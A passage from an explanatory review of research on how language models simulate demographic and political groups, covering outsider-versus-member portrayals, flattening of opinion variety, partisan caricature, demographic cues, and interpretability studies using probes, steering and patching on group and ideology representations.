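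None of this proves author inference, because a model could have learned the same general patterns entirely from second-hand text rather than from group members' own writing. Before 2019, journalists and political scientists had written at length about conservatives' distrust of government and liberals' support for public health measures. Someone who had read only their articles could have predicted the split over masks.

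The tests also don't measure how well a model infers who is writing, which is the first half of the mixture formula. Kozlowski and colleagues told the model the speaker's politics, and Verasight gave it demographic traits. A model that could only answer "What would a conservative think of this?" would have done just as well.

A correct answer also doesn't show how a model reached it. Anthis and colleagues use the term "alienness" for results that match human behaviour on the surface but come from a process unlike a human one. In their example, researchers found that a small network added numbers using trigonometry. They also cite studies of personality tests in which models reproduced the broad patterns but were less accurate on individual questions. Similarly, Gemini reproduced a subreddit's overall tone better than its reaction to each story.

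A more direct test would be to remove poll reports and political commentary from the training text, train the model again and check whether it could still predict the split over masks from what liberals and conservatives had written themselves. If the training text is public, as Olmo 3's is, researchers could also search it for the documents most likely to have supplied an answer. Kozlowski and colleagues propose that developers train a model on text in chronological order and save a copy at each date. Researchers could then compare the copies from just before and just after an event to see how public discussion of it changed the model's answers. This would be expensive, and many web pages carry the wrong date, so a copy meant to stop in 2019 could easily contain text from 2020.

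## Does the model describe groups as their members do or as outsiders do?

A model can learn about blind people's lives from what blind people write, or from what sighted people write about them. Similarly, GPT-3's predictions about conservatives and masks could have come from text written by conservatives or by others about them. When members and outsiders describe a group differently, the model's answers can show whose descriptions it mostly learned from.

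### Why a label may call up an outsider

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives a reason to expect models to describe groups as outsiders do. People rarely mention their demographic group when they write online. A blind woman who reviews a film or complains about her rent has no reason to mention that she is blind, so a model can't connect those opinions with the word "blind". Texts that do contain the word may come from blind people, but they also come from relatives, doctors, charities and journalists. When a researcher tells a model to answer as a blind person, the word "blind" links the prompt to all these texts.

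Wang and colleagues also argue that pretraining flattens groups, removing the variety within them, because training rewards a model for likely text. A group's most common view therefore crowds out its other views, along with differences between subgroups such as Black women and white women.

This part of the argument is weaker, because pretraining penalises a model for leaving out minority views. In the hypothetical town, churchgoers oppose Sunday opening by 60 to 40. A model that predicts exactly 60/40 has an average error of 0.97 bits on their stated views. A model that puts 99 per cent on "no" has an average error of 2.67 bits, because it gives only 1 per cent to a view that 40 per cent of them hold. If models do portray groups as more uniform than they are, the cause is more likely to be post-training, a model too small to have learned about subgroups, or the outsiders' text itself, since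 a columnist who mentions churchgoers in passing seldom describes the 40 per cent who disagree.

### Members' accounts and outsiders' imitations

To test their argument, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 Americans. For each of 16 identities, 100 members answered for themselves and 100 other people answered as they imagined a member would. The identities covered race, gender, age, disability and four combinations of race and gender. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models were told to speak from the perspective of someone with each identity, and wrote 100 answers for each. All the answers were free text. One question asked what it is like to be someone with that identity in America today. Others asked about political issues such as immigration and gun regulation, or asked for a judgement, such as whether a message was offensive.

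The researchers deleted phrases that revealed the identity, such as "as a woman", and converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. They then checked whether each model answer was closer to the nearest member's answer or to the nearest imitation. They used this and five other measures of similarity on four models, making 24 comparisons per identity for each question.

On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, they were closer to the imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people. Wang and colleagues do not report a similarly consistent pattern for the other identities, which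 included Black and Asian people, Baby Boomers and people with attention deficit disorder. The judgement tasks showed no outsider pattern, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

GPT-4 gave an outsider's account when asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision. It wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is how a sighted person might well imagine that impaired vision affects someone's view of immigration.

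Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans seldom bring up their own race, so the phrase "white person" comes largely from other people, and non-binary and blind people are often the subject of other people's debates. This explanation fits the results, but the team didn't check it by counting who uses these labels in training text.

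The test also has weaknesses. Members' own answers often did not differ significantly from the imitations, so a model's answers being closer to the imitations may not mean much. Some participants also seem to have used chatbots. One researcher read several sets of answers and judged that a model had probably written 8 of the 100 imitations of women and 6 of the 100 imitations of non-binary people, compared with none of the women's own answers and 2 of the non-binary people's. Even a few such answers could affect the results, because the main measure uses only the nearest match, and the nearest match to a model's answer might easily be one that another model wrote.

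The models' answers also differed more from one identity to another than the outsiders' imitations did. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar with word associations. People's own associations hardly depended on their social group. When people were explicitly thinking about group differences, their answers became moderately easier to sort by group but still varied a lot. The models' answers followed a very different pattern and were less varied than people's at every temperature tested. So the models may be worse at describing groups than ordinary outsiders, who know from experience that people in a group differ.

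### Less variety than people

Flattening was the most consistent result in the study by Wang and colleagues. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories (for example, from conservative to liberal), GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's 100 answers typically fell into only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models kept writing about how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. The real non-binary participants described more complicated situations, and one used both "he" and "they".

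Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its responses still varied less in meaning than people's did, even though their wording was as varied.

All four models had been through some form of post-training, so this result can't show whether the flattening began in pretraining. One of the small models had been trained on dialogues without refusals or moralising, and its answers were flat too, but it had still been trained as an assistant. OpenAI's models gave the flattest answers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how the company trains them.

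### Caricatures of partisans

Political opinion is a useful test because surveys show how far apart the parties really are. In a working draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave models the profiles of people from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had the models answer 30 policy questions as those people. The models relied heavily on party and used other traits much less accurately. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's median error in the share of each group that supported a policy, and how often it correctly predicted which side the group's majority took.

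| Group | People | Median error (points) | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 9.1 | 80% |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 10.6 | 90% |
| Independents | 5,168 | 11.1 | 70% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.0 | 80% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 9.1 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 15.5 | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 28.8 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27.3 | 50% |

The model's error for Republicans was 29 points, which is not visible in the national figure because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. All the other models also had larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats, although the gap was narrower for GPT-5 mini (19 points compared with 11). On a single left-to-right scale, 26 of 27 models put the two parties further apart than they really are.

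Shor and colleagues conclude that models do badly on rare groups such as Black Republicans. The table only partly supports this. GPT-3.5's median error was no larger for Black Republicans than for white ones, so most of the problem came from how it represented Republicans in general. But it correctly predicted which side most Black Republicans took only half the time, no better than chance. On many issues, Republicans and Black Americans tend to hold opposing views, so a stereotype of either group is little help in predicting what Black Republicans think.

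The exaggerated gap between the parties fits the idea that models describe groups as outsiders do, since people also tend to have a distorted picture of their opponents. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Republicans write a great deal about their own views, and post-training may bias a model against them. Post-training also roughly doubles the differences between simulated groups, as a later section explains.

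### Names, labels and dialect

If a group label leads a model to give an outsider's view, a less direct clue might bring out the members' own views. Wang and colleagues tried replacing "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because on the web a name usually identifies the author of a text, while a label usually identifies its subject. The names mostly brought the answers closer to those of real Black men and women, though not all the way and not for every model. They made less difference for white men and women. This is some of the best evidence that models learn both how a group's members express themselves and how outsiders portray them, and that the prompt affects which of these appears.

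*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) also found that how often models produced stereotypes depended on how the prompt introduced the person. Descriptions of non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were especially stereotyped. The descriptions focused on gender for non-binary people and on religion for Middle Eastern people, and models sometimes switched language when the persona was Hispanic. Black personas often spoke of "strength" and "resilience".

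*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of clue on a much larger scale. In 14.8 million prompts, a user asked for advice about symptoms, a salary or a possible breach of the law. The prompt signalled that the user was Black or white through a first name, an explicit note, or earlier conversations by a real person of that group. In some prompts the user wrote in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The researchers measured how much each clue changed the answer to each prompt, then correlated these changes.

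Different clues to the same race produced changes that correlated at only about 0.66. The same kind of clue produced almost identical changes for Black and white users, with a correlation of about 0.98. That similarity is not a fault in itself, because the right advice did not depend on race, but it means that the form of the clue mattered more than the race it signalled. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, the model appeared to favour Black users with one clue and white users with another.

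One reason is that the models rarely inferred race from many of the clues. When the researchers asked the models to name the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3 per cent of the time from an explicit note, but only 9.7 per cent of the time from dialect and less than 2 per cent of the time from earlier conversations. Another reason is that the clues also change other features of the prompt. The dialect makes sentences simpler, for example, and earlier conversations make the prompt longer. OLMo 2, a small open model, never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet its advice still changed with the dialect, so it must have been responding to the wording itself.

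This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of author inference, in which a model forms one judgement about the writer's race and then answers accordingly. If models did this, indirect clues should shift answers much as naming the group does. The experiment is not a direct test, however, because the models were advising the user rather than predicting the user's opinions, and one first name gives a model far less information than the long texts from which GPT-4 inferred where Reddit users lived.

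The order in which a model receives facts about people can change the opinions it simulates for them. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about the same 200 people in 100 random orders. Simulated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 per cent.

A model trained on members' own writing does not need a clue in the prompt. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested two ways of getting Phi-3, a small model, to answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a group would. One was to tell the model that it belonged to the group, such as Germans or older people. The other was to use versions of the model that other people had trained further on posts from forums such as r/AskAGerman. Training on members' posts matched the groups' answer shares better than the label did, as we would expect if the label evokes outsiders'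 views of the group. However, it was slightly worse at reproducing which opinions go together, and neither method was very good at this. The extra training may also have helped simply by making the model write less like an assistant.

### Which groups do models match worst?

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues made the first broad comparison, between nine models and 60 American groups in Pew Research Center polls. When the prompt didn't describe a person, the typical model's opinions were about as far from the general public's as Democrats' are from Republicans' on climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public than any of the models. All the models reflected the opinions of older people, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

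They then tried steering the models towards 22 of the groups on 500 divisive questions, using the best of three prompts each time. Most models matched the groups' opinions a little better, but the improvement was about the same for each group, so the models still matched the same groups worst. One of the post-trained models, text-davinci-003, often put more than 99 per cent of the probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden. Its answers resembled the most common opinion among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups.

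The low scores for older and widowed people need careful interpretation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that a model that spreads its answers evenly looks furthest from the groups whose members agree most, and these were among them. A later result is consistent with this explanation. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had models predict individual answers to the International Social Survey Programme, which covers more than 30 countries. On two of its subjects, the role of government and social networks, the models predicted people over 55 better than younger people. Greater agreement among older people could explain both findings, because it would make their individual answers easier to guess while moving their overall split further from that of a model that spreads its answers evenly.

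Most models in *SocioBench* got only 33 to 39 per cent of answers right, compared with 22 per cent for random guessing. On questions about religion and social inequality, accuracy was generally lower for African respondents than for those from Europe, North America and Oceania. The researchers suggest that models do worse on some subjects because the training data contains less about them. The same might be true of continents, but they did not test this. They also did not compare the models with a simple predictor, which would show whether some continents' answers are just harder to guess.

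Within the United States, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) measured whether giving a model a demographic label, such as telling it to answer as a Black person, brings its judgements closer to that group's. It compared 23 open-weight models with 43,402 judgements by 971 people of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. Without a label, every model was closest to people with college degrees, and most were closer to white people than to Black or Asian people. Adding a label to a base model brought it closer to every racial and gender group. For assistants, the average effect was near zero because the label brought them closer to white people and men but further from Black people, Asian people and women.

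The table shows why for offensiveness ratings. The first column of figures gives each group's difference from the average rating on a 100-point scale. The other columns show how far the label moved the models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | +5.2 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| White people | −1.8 | −7.0 | −2.6 |
| Asian people | −0.3 | −3.1 | +1.0 |
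| Women | +0.3 | −2.6 | +3.9 |
| Men | +0.6 | −4.4 | −0.4 |

Black people found the comments more offensive than average, and the assistants exaggerated this difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, but the assistants noticeably overstated them, in line with the belief that women take offence more easily.

The base models look better if we compare groups with each other. With labels, their offensiveness ratings were 7.5 points higher for Black people than for white people, close to the real gap of 7.0, while the assistants' gap was 10.6. But on politeness, where Black people gave ratings 2.9 points higher than white people, the labels moved both kinds of model's ratings in the wrong direction. Much of the base models' improvement also had nothing to do with the groups, because without labels they rated everything as too offensive, and any label tended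 to lower their ratings.

Combinations of traits cause further errors. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six models answered 20 questions as 978 people from a national survey. Among white and Hispanic Americans, women were more concerned about the climate than men. Among Black Americans, women were slightly less concerned. The models made women more concerned in all three groups. They had apparently learned a generalisation that is true of most American women and applied it to everyone. (The survey included only about 100 Black respondents, so the real difference among them is uncertain.)

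In this study the models tended to understate differences between groups, overestimating concern among the less concerned groups and underestimating it among the more concerned ones. The amount of information in the prompt may explain part of this. When the prompt gave a person's gender but not their race, the models overestimated women's concern relative to men's by 13.5 points. When it gave the full profile, they underestimated it by 2.1 points. The models seem to rely on a stereotype when given only a label, and further facts can weaken that effect.

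Too little text could explain the poor results for African respondents, but not those for white people or Republicans, who write an enormous amount. Text written by outsiders is a better explanation of the results for white, blind and non-binary people, whom others often describe by their label. Neither explains why a label helps base models but makes assistants worse for some groups, which suggests that post-training plays a part. Models' internal structure for race and religion is also weak, as the next section explains. None of these studies measured how much of the training text about a group was written by its members, but researchers could estimate this by sampling a public collection such as Olmo 3's.

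### How an outsider can get the average right

Outsiders' descriptions of a group can be accurate. Democrats know, for example, that most Republicans oppose stricter gun laws. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) tests models for what psychologists call a kernel of truth, the idea that stereotypes have some basis in real differences. If a stereotype is right about which way two groups differ, a model that repeats it will be right about that too.

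A model may even predict a group's judgements better than most human outsiders do. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people made much larger errors when predicting the other gender's judgements than when predicting their own gender's, especially when women predicted men's. The errors of gpt-oss-120B were about the same for men and women. The model belongs to neither group, but it has learned from text by and about both.

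Variety within a group is a different matter. The variation in a population's answers has two parts:

total variation = variation between group averages + average variation within groups

In the hypothetical town, 40 per cent of churchgoers and 80 per cent of everyone else favour Sunday opening. If we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of the answers is 0.230. The difference between the two groups' averages accounts for 0.038 of this, or about a sixth. The other five-sixths comes from disagreement within each group. An outsider who knew exactly how the groups differ on average therefore could not explain most of the disagreement in town.

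For a yes-or-no question, the percentage in favour is enough to show how a group's answers are distributed, because 40 per cent in favour means 60 per cent against. A poll report gives that percentage, but a stereotype usually doesn't. "Churchgoers are against Sunday opening" is an equally fair summary whether 60 or 95 per cent of them are against it. With more than two options, even a correct average is not enough. If half of a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 3, a model that always answers 2 matches the average, although no member gave that answer.

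Members' own posts do contain the missing information, since churchgoers who want the shops open can write about it too. But they may well not mention going to church, in which case a model given only the word "churchgoer" has little reason to predict that opinion.

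## Where inside the network are groups and their opinions represented?

The studies so far compared a model's input text with its answers. When a developer releases a model's weights, researchers can also examine the calculations in between. They can check whether the word "churchgoer" makes the network represent anything about churchgoers' opinions, and whether the model's answer depends on that representation.

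### Reading and changing activations

A language model converts each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a few dozen layers, each of which adds something to it. The numbers it computes for a particular text are called activations. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a component called an MLP, which transforms the result. A final step, the unembedding, turns the list from the last layer into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

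A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some property of the text, such as the writer's party, from the activations:

prediction = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The x values are activations, and the θ values are weights that researchers fit to labelled examples. The weights define a direction, like the one from "king" to "queen" in the work on hidden concepts by Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues. If a probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

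To test whether a model uses the information represented in its activations, researchers change the activations partway through the calculation and see whether the output changes. Steering pushes the activations along a direction, while patching replaces some of them with activations from a different prompt.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as one demographic group.

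### A direction from liberal to conservative

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three small assistant models to write statements in the voice of 552 American politicians, the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president. They recorded the activations of all 1,024 attention heads in each model just before each statement began. They trained a probe on each head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

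The best head in each model gave a rank correlation of about 0.85 on politicians left out of the probe's training. Many heads in the middle layers, roughly the 10th to the 20th of 32, reached 0.8. More flexible probes did no better, which suggests that the models represent this property as a simple direction.

A probe could reach a correlation of 0.85 mostly by recognising each politician's party. If two parties are equal in size and their scores don't overlap, giving every Democrat one score and every Republican another produces a correlation of 0.87. That Congress nearly met both conditions.

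The second test is more convincing because it used news outlets, whereas the probes had been trained on members of Congress. Kim and colleagues prompted the models to write as various outlets and applied the same probes without retraining them. For Llama 2, the 32 best heads together predicted published ratings of the outlets' slant with a correlation of 0.80, so the probes must have picked up something more general than a list of lawmakers. Shifting the activations of these heads along the direction also made the models' text more liberal or more conservative.

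The prompts in this study named well-known politicians and outlets. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used text without names, consisting of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small assistant model, for the party of each tweet's author, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. A probe on its 18th layer separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

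These two figures measure different things. Tam also reports that the parties' average positions along the probe's direction were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both sets of tweets have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a dividing line halfway between the two averages would sort about 83 per cent of tweets correctly. That is still far more accurate than the model's own answers, though only the probe had labelled tweets to learn from.

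Tam then steered the model along this direction while it completed 150 political sentences. When steered left, it continued "Medicare for All would" by describing a fairer and more effective system. When steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers", in a quotation that it attributed to a real Republican congressman and apparently made up. Other stances did not change. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was steered, citing a Democratic senator in one case and medical charities in the other.

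Removing the direction did not reliably make the text neutral either. Without it, the model called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care", which is a conservative argument. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removes. Hu, Yang and colleagues similarly warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix up different concepts.

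Tam's probe could equally be detecting who is writing or what the text argues. The two are hard to separate because Republican politicians mostly tweet Republican arguments. If the direction represents the slant of the text, it is unsurprising that pushing the model along it produces slanted text. Non-political tweets would make a better test, as non-political posts did when Lee, Kim and colleagues had models predict the politics of Reddit users.

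### Gender, race and class

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) looked for representations of the user's traits. They trained probes on 2,500 artificial prompts in which users stated their gender, race and whether they were rich or poor. Each prompt also mentioned someone with different traits, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn to identify the user's traits rather than any trait in the text. In the three largest of the four models, the probes identified all three traits almost perfectly.

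They then applied these probes to users who gave only indirect clues. For Magistral, a French model, the probes' readings matched the usual gender of a first name and the most common race for a surname with AUCs above 0.98. When the clue was a job, the gender reading correlated with the real share of women in that occupation at 0.79 to 0.87, depending on the model. The class reading correlated less strongly with wages (0.40 to 0.70).

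The readings also matched people's stereotypes. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans rated foods, sports, vehicles and other items on scales for gender, race and class. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B ordered pairs of items the same way as these people about 80 per cent of the time for gender and race and 68 per cent for class, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Steering showed that the models could use these directions. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti pushed activations along the race direction, the models' guesses about where a user's parents came from shifted between Nigeria and France. Without steering, gpt-oss-20B suggested dance and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names. This is good evidence that a model can infer traits from indirect clues and use them in its responses. However, the outputs were recommendations and guesses about the user, not the opinions such a user would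 hold.

Real conversations contain much weaker clues to a user's traits. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on chats by people who had stated their traits. In some later layers, the probes nearly always did better than guessing, but their performance was low. Tonneau and colleagues had found the same weakness in model outputs, where GPT-5.2 almost never identified a user's race from earlier conversations.

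Race is harder to locate than political party. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied three small assistants using a dataset of toxic statements about minorities and another of hospital notes. They found units that responded to race, but these were spread through the network and mixed with related subjects. In Llama 3.1, one unit associated with Asian people promoted the names of Chinese places and another promoted Chinese surnames. In all three models, units associated with Native Americans promoted words such as "colonial". When the researchers reversed the effect of the race-related units, some biased predictions changed but much of the bias remained.

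The toxic statements are about minorities rather than by them, so these units may well represent a group as a subject of discussion. That would fit the idea that a racial label evokes outsiders' descriptions. But such associations are likely to appear when the dataset consists of hostile statements, and posts by Native Americans about their own lives might give a different result.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) also had trouble isolating race. Steering showed that racial information affected a model's credit decisions, but sparse autoencoders found no features for race. The paper suggests that the information is spread across many features, or that the autoencoders were too small to separate it.

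### Do models represent more than their answers show?

In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026) looked for internal representations of groups' opinions, as distinct from directions for ideology or race. They trained probes to predict the full distribution of answers that each of 22 demographic groups gave to survey questions. The probes' predictions were 52 to 66 per cent closer to the human distributions than the models' own outputs. This was competitive with training the models further on such data, and took about a three-hundredth of the computation.

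The information appeared quickly in the middle layers, and the researchers traced the loss to the unembedding, the only step between the last activations and the output. If a probe can read a group's answers from those activations but the output does not match them, the mismatch must arise in the unembedding. Pretraining does not require the probabilities of "A" and "B" to equal the shares of poll respondents who chose those answers. The preference for the letter A that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found may be part of the same problem.

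Jahanparast and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to find features in the attention heads that responded selectively to particular groups. Changing these features moved the models' answers closer to some groups' answers and further from others'. This contrasts with the failed search for race features in the credit study, although the models, tasks and autoencoders were different.

Similar gaps exist for facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise correct answers from three models' activations. On average, the classifiers measured 40 per cent more factual knowledge than methods based on the models' token probabilities.

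Researchers train opinion probes on real survey answers, though, so a probe can learn that people rarely all choose the same option, or that most people give a certain kind of answer to a certain kind of question. Learning this could bring its predictions much closer to every group's distribution even if the model represents no differences between the groups. The size of the improvement therefore doesn't show how much of it comes from information about group differences.

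### Comparing distances between groups

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether groups with similar opinions are also close together inside a model. This avoids the weakness of opinion probes because it compares two sets of distances and does not train anything on survey answers. An invented example with three groups shows how it works:

| Pair of groups | Distance in the survey | Distance in the model |
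|---|---|---|
| Young Democrats and older Democrats | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Older Democrats and older Republicans | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Young Democrats and older Republicans | 0.35 | 0.04 |

The survey distance is the average Wasserstein distance between the two groups' answers over many questions. The model distance is the cosine distance between the activations that the two descriptions produce, which is 0 when both lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. The two scales have different units, so only the order of the pairs matters. In the survey the pairs rank 1, 2, 3 from closest to furthest, and in the model they rank 1, 3, 2. With d for the difference between a pair's two ranks and n for the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

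ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

The model correctly places the two Democratic groups closest together but mixes up the other two distances. A model could also score 1 here and still be badly wrong about every group's answers, for example if it estimated them all as 20 points too liberal.

Robbani did this with Mistral-7B, a small base model, and surveys from the Pew Research Center. Each of the 169 groups combined two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 30 to 49. Robbani compared groups only with others defined by the same two kinds of trait, and measured the distances at 1,089 locations: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLPs, and 33 points in the main stream of numbers between layers.

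With so many locations, one will match the survey quite well by luck. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head still typically reached a correlation between 0.2 and 0.3. To correct for this, Robbani chose the best head using part of the data and scored it on the rest. The middle column of the table gives the corrected correlations. The last column comes from a separate test, described below.

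| Traits | Correlation with survey distances | Gain from swapping the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.017 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.019 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.002 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.003 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.018 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.003 |

The network therefore arranges groups defined by age and party, or by education and income, in roughly the way their opinions would predict. The match is only loose for groups defined by race and religion, and their arrangement changed a good deal when Robbani reworded the description. One attention head in the 11th layer matched the surveys fairly well for all six combinations. The attention heads matched the surveys better than the main stream did, perhaps because the stream adds together the output of every component and dilutes the few that carry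 this information.

Some of the match comes from the words in the descriptions. Income brackets and levels of education have a natural order, and even a small language model that only compares the meanings of phrases would place neighbouring brackets close together. After Robbani allowed for this, the 11th-layer head's correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35. For race and religion, the remaining correlation could have been due to chance. The correlations for the other combinations weakened less.

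The same ranking of traits, with race and religion last, appeared in a second base model, Qwen3-8B. The results were nearly the same in two versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained further to simulate people, even though that training included ten billion tokens of data on human behaviour.

### Does the answer depend on the group?

Robbani next replaced the entire identity in the prompt, for example turning a young Democrat into an older Republican, and measured how much closer the predicted answers came to those of the new group:

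gain = distance(prediction for A, real answers of B) − distance(prediction for B, real answers of B)

Swapping the whole identity improved the match by about 0.004 on average, less than 2 per cent of the total prediction error of about 0.37. The six gains in the table come from a different set of questions. Three are larger than this average and three are smaller, and the largest is only 0.019. For an assistant version of Mistral-7B, the gain was 3.9 per cent of the error.

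The 2 per cent figure makes the model look slightly worse than it is, because much of the error has nothing to do with groups and would remain even with perfect information about group differences. For age and party, the model's answers differed from the survey by 0.300 on average, while predicting the other groups' average answer to the same question gave an error of only 0.133. One of Robbani's examples is easier to interpret. On a question where two age groups differed by 11 points, swapping the identity moved the prediction by 1.7 points, about 15 per cent of the real gap.

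The model also wasn't more likely to use its arrangement of groups when that arrangement was more accurate. Robbani patched all 32 heads in one layer at a time, replacing their activations with those from a prompt about another group. The only clear effect was in the 11th layer for race and ideology, one of the combinations that the network arranged least accurately. For the two combinations it arranged most accurately, no layer had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Patching only the one generally accurate head made predictions for race and religion worse in all 12 pairs of groups.

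These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Jahanparast and colleagues, who changed group features and found that the answers changed accordingly. One reason may be that an intervention can push activations well beyond the values that a prompt normally produces. A feature can then affect the answer when researchers amplify it but make little difference when only a prompt's description activates it. The studies also used different measures. Jahanparast and colleagues measured how close a prediction came to each group's answers, while Robbani measured whether the relations between groups were correct.

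There is a deeper disagreement about what the model has learned. If the unembedding causes the loss, the group differences should be present in the activations, ready for a better final step to read out. Robbani's own probe on the 11th-layer head came 21 to 31 per cent closer to the survey than the model's answers did, which agrees with Jahanparast and colleagues. But when Robbani used probes to rank the groups on single questions, they almost completely failed:

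| Source of the ranking | Average correlation with the real ranking |
|---|---|
| Probe on the single head | −0.05 to 0.07 |
| Probe on the whole 11th layer | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| The model's own answers | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| Highest possible, given survey noise | 0.81 to 0.86 |

The probes must therefore have improved mostly by better predicting how people in general answer each question. Averaged over hundreds of questions, the network's arrangement of groups is roughly right, but it is too imprecise to show how each group would answer a particular question. Later layers could contain more precise information, since the 11th is only a third of the way through the network. Jahanparast and colleagues could help settle this by checking how well their probes predict the gaps between groups, as well as each group's answers.

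Robbani's result can't be true of language models in general. GPT-3's predicted votes clearly depended on the party in the prompt, and the newer assistants that Suchecki and Florès tested relied far too much on the description. The patching experiments covered only Mistral-7B, a small model, and Robbani read its answers only from the probabilities of the option letters. A fixed preference for one letter could hide most of the effect of an identity on those probabilities, and Robbani acknowledges that free-text answers might depend more on identity.

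### Forecasting elections from activations

If activations contain more about groups than the answers do, they should give better forecasts. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, tested this on national elections in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand with seven small and medium-sized models. They call the method mechanistic forecasting, and it has three steps:

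1. Train a probe for each party on its policy positions, taken from websites that help voters choose a party, and find the parts of the MLPs that point in the same direction as the probe and make the party's name more likely.
2. Give the model descriptions of voters and record how strongly each description activates these parts.
3. Average the activations over all voters in a category, such as an age group, and convert them into shares for each party.

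The team then checked whether these shares or the model's ordinary output probabilities came closer to election surveys. They had trained the probes on party programmes, without data on how any group voted, so the probes could not have picked up the answers from the survey. This makes the comparison a cleaner test of what the model had learned than one using probes trained on polls.

Activations often gave better estimates for age, education and employment in the United States and Britain, but did worse for demographic traits in New Zealand. For voters' own political orientation, they helped most in Britain and much less in the Netherlands. Ball and colleagues suggest that activations help most when a trait is only loosely related to party, so the model has to combine many weak signals. Activations also helped more often in assistants than in base models, which suggests that post-training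 moves the outputs away from the survey results but leaves some of the internal information intact.

The practical benefit is uncertain, because a forecaster has to decide in advance whether to trust the activations or the output. Ball and colleagues propose using the activations when the output is spread over many options, but they estimated the benefit of this rule mainly from cases in which the activations had already done better. They also count how often the activations did better, which can make many tiny improvements look impressive.

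### Can activations show where an opinion came from?

A direction that runs from liberal to conservative looks the same whether the network learned it from partisans' own posts, newspaper columns or polls. Researchers therefore have to compare what they find inside the network with text from known sources.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, studied how political personas change the way models represent words. They told eight assistants to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and recorded how the models represented about 9,500 common words and 33 contrasts such as good–bad and soft–hard. With no persona, Llama 3.1 8B's representations of "liberal" and "good" were unrelated. As a liberal, the model placed words with liberal associations towards "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and as a conservative it placed words with conservative associations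 towards "good" (0.79). The conservative persona also linked "hard" more closely with "strong" and "good".

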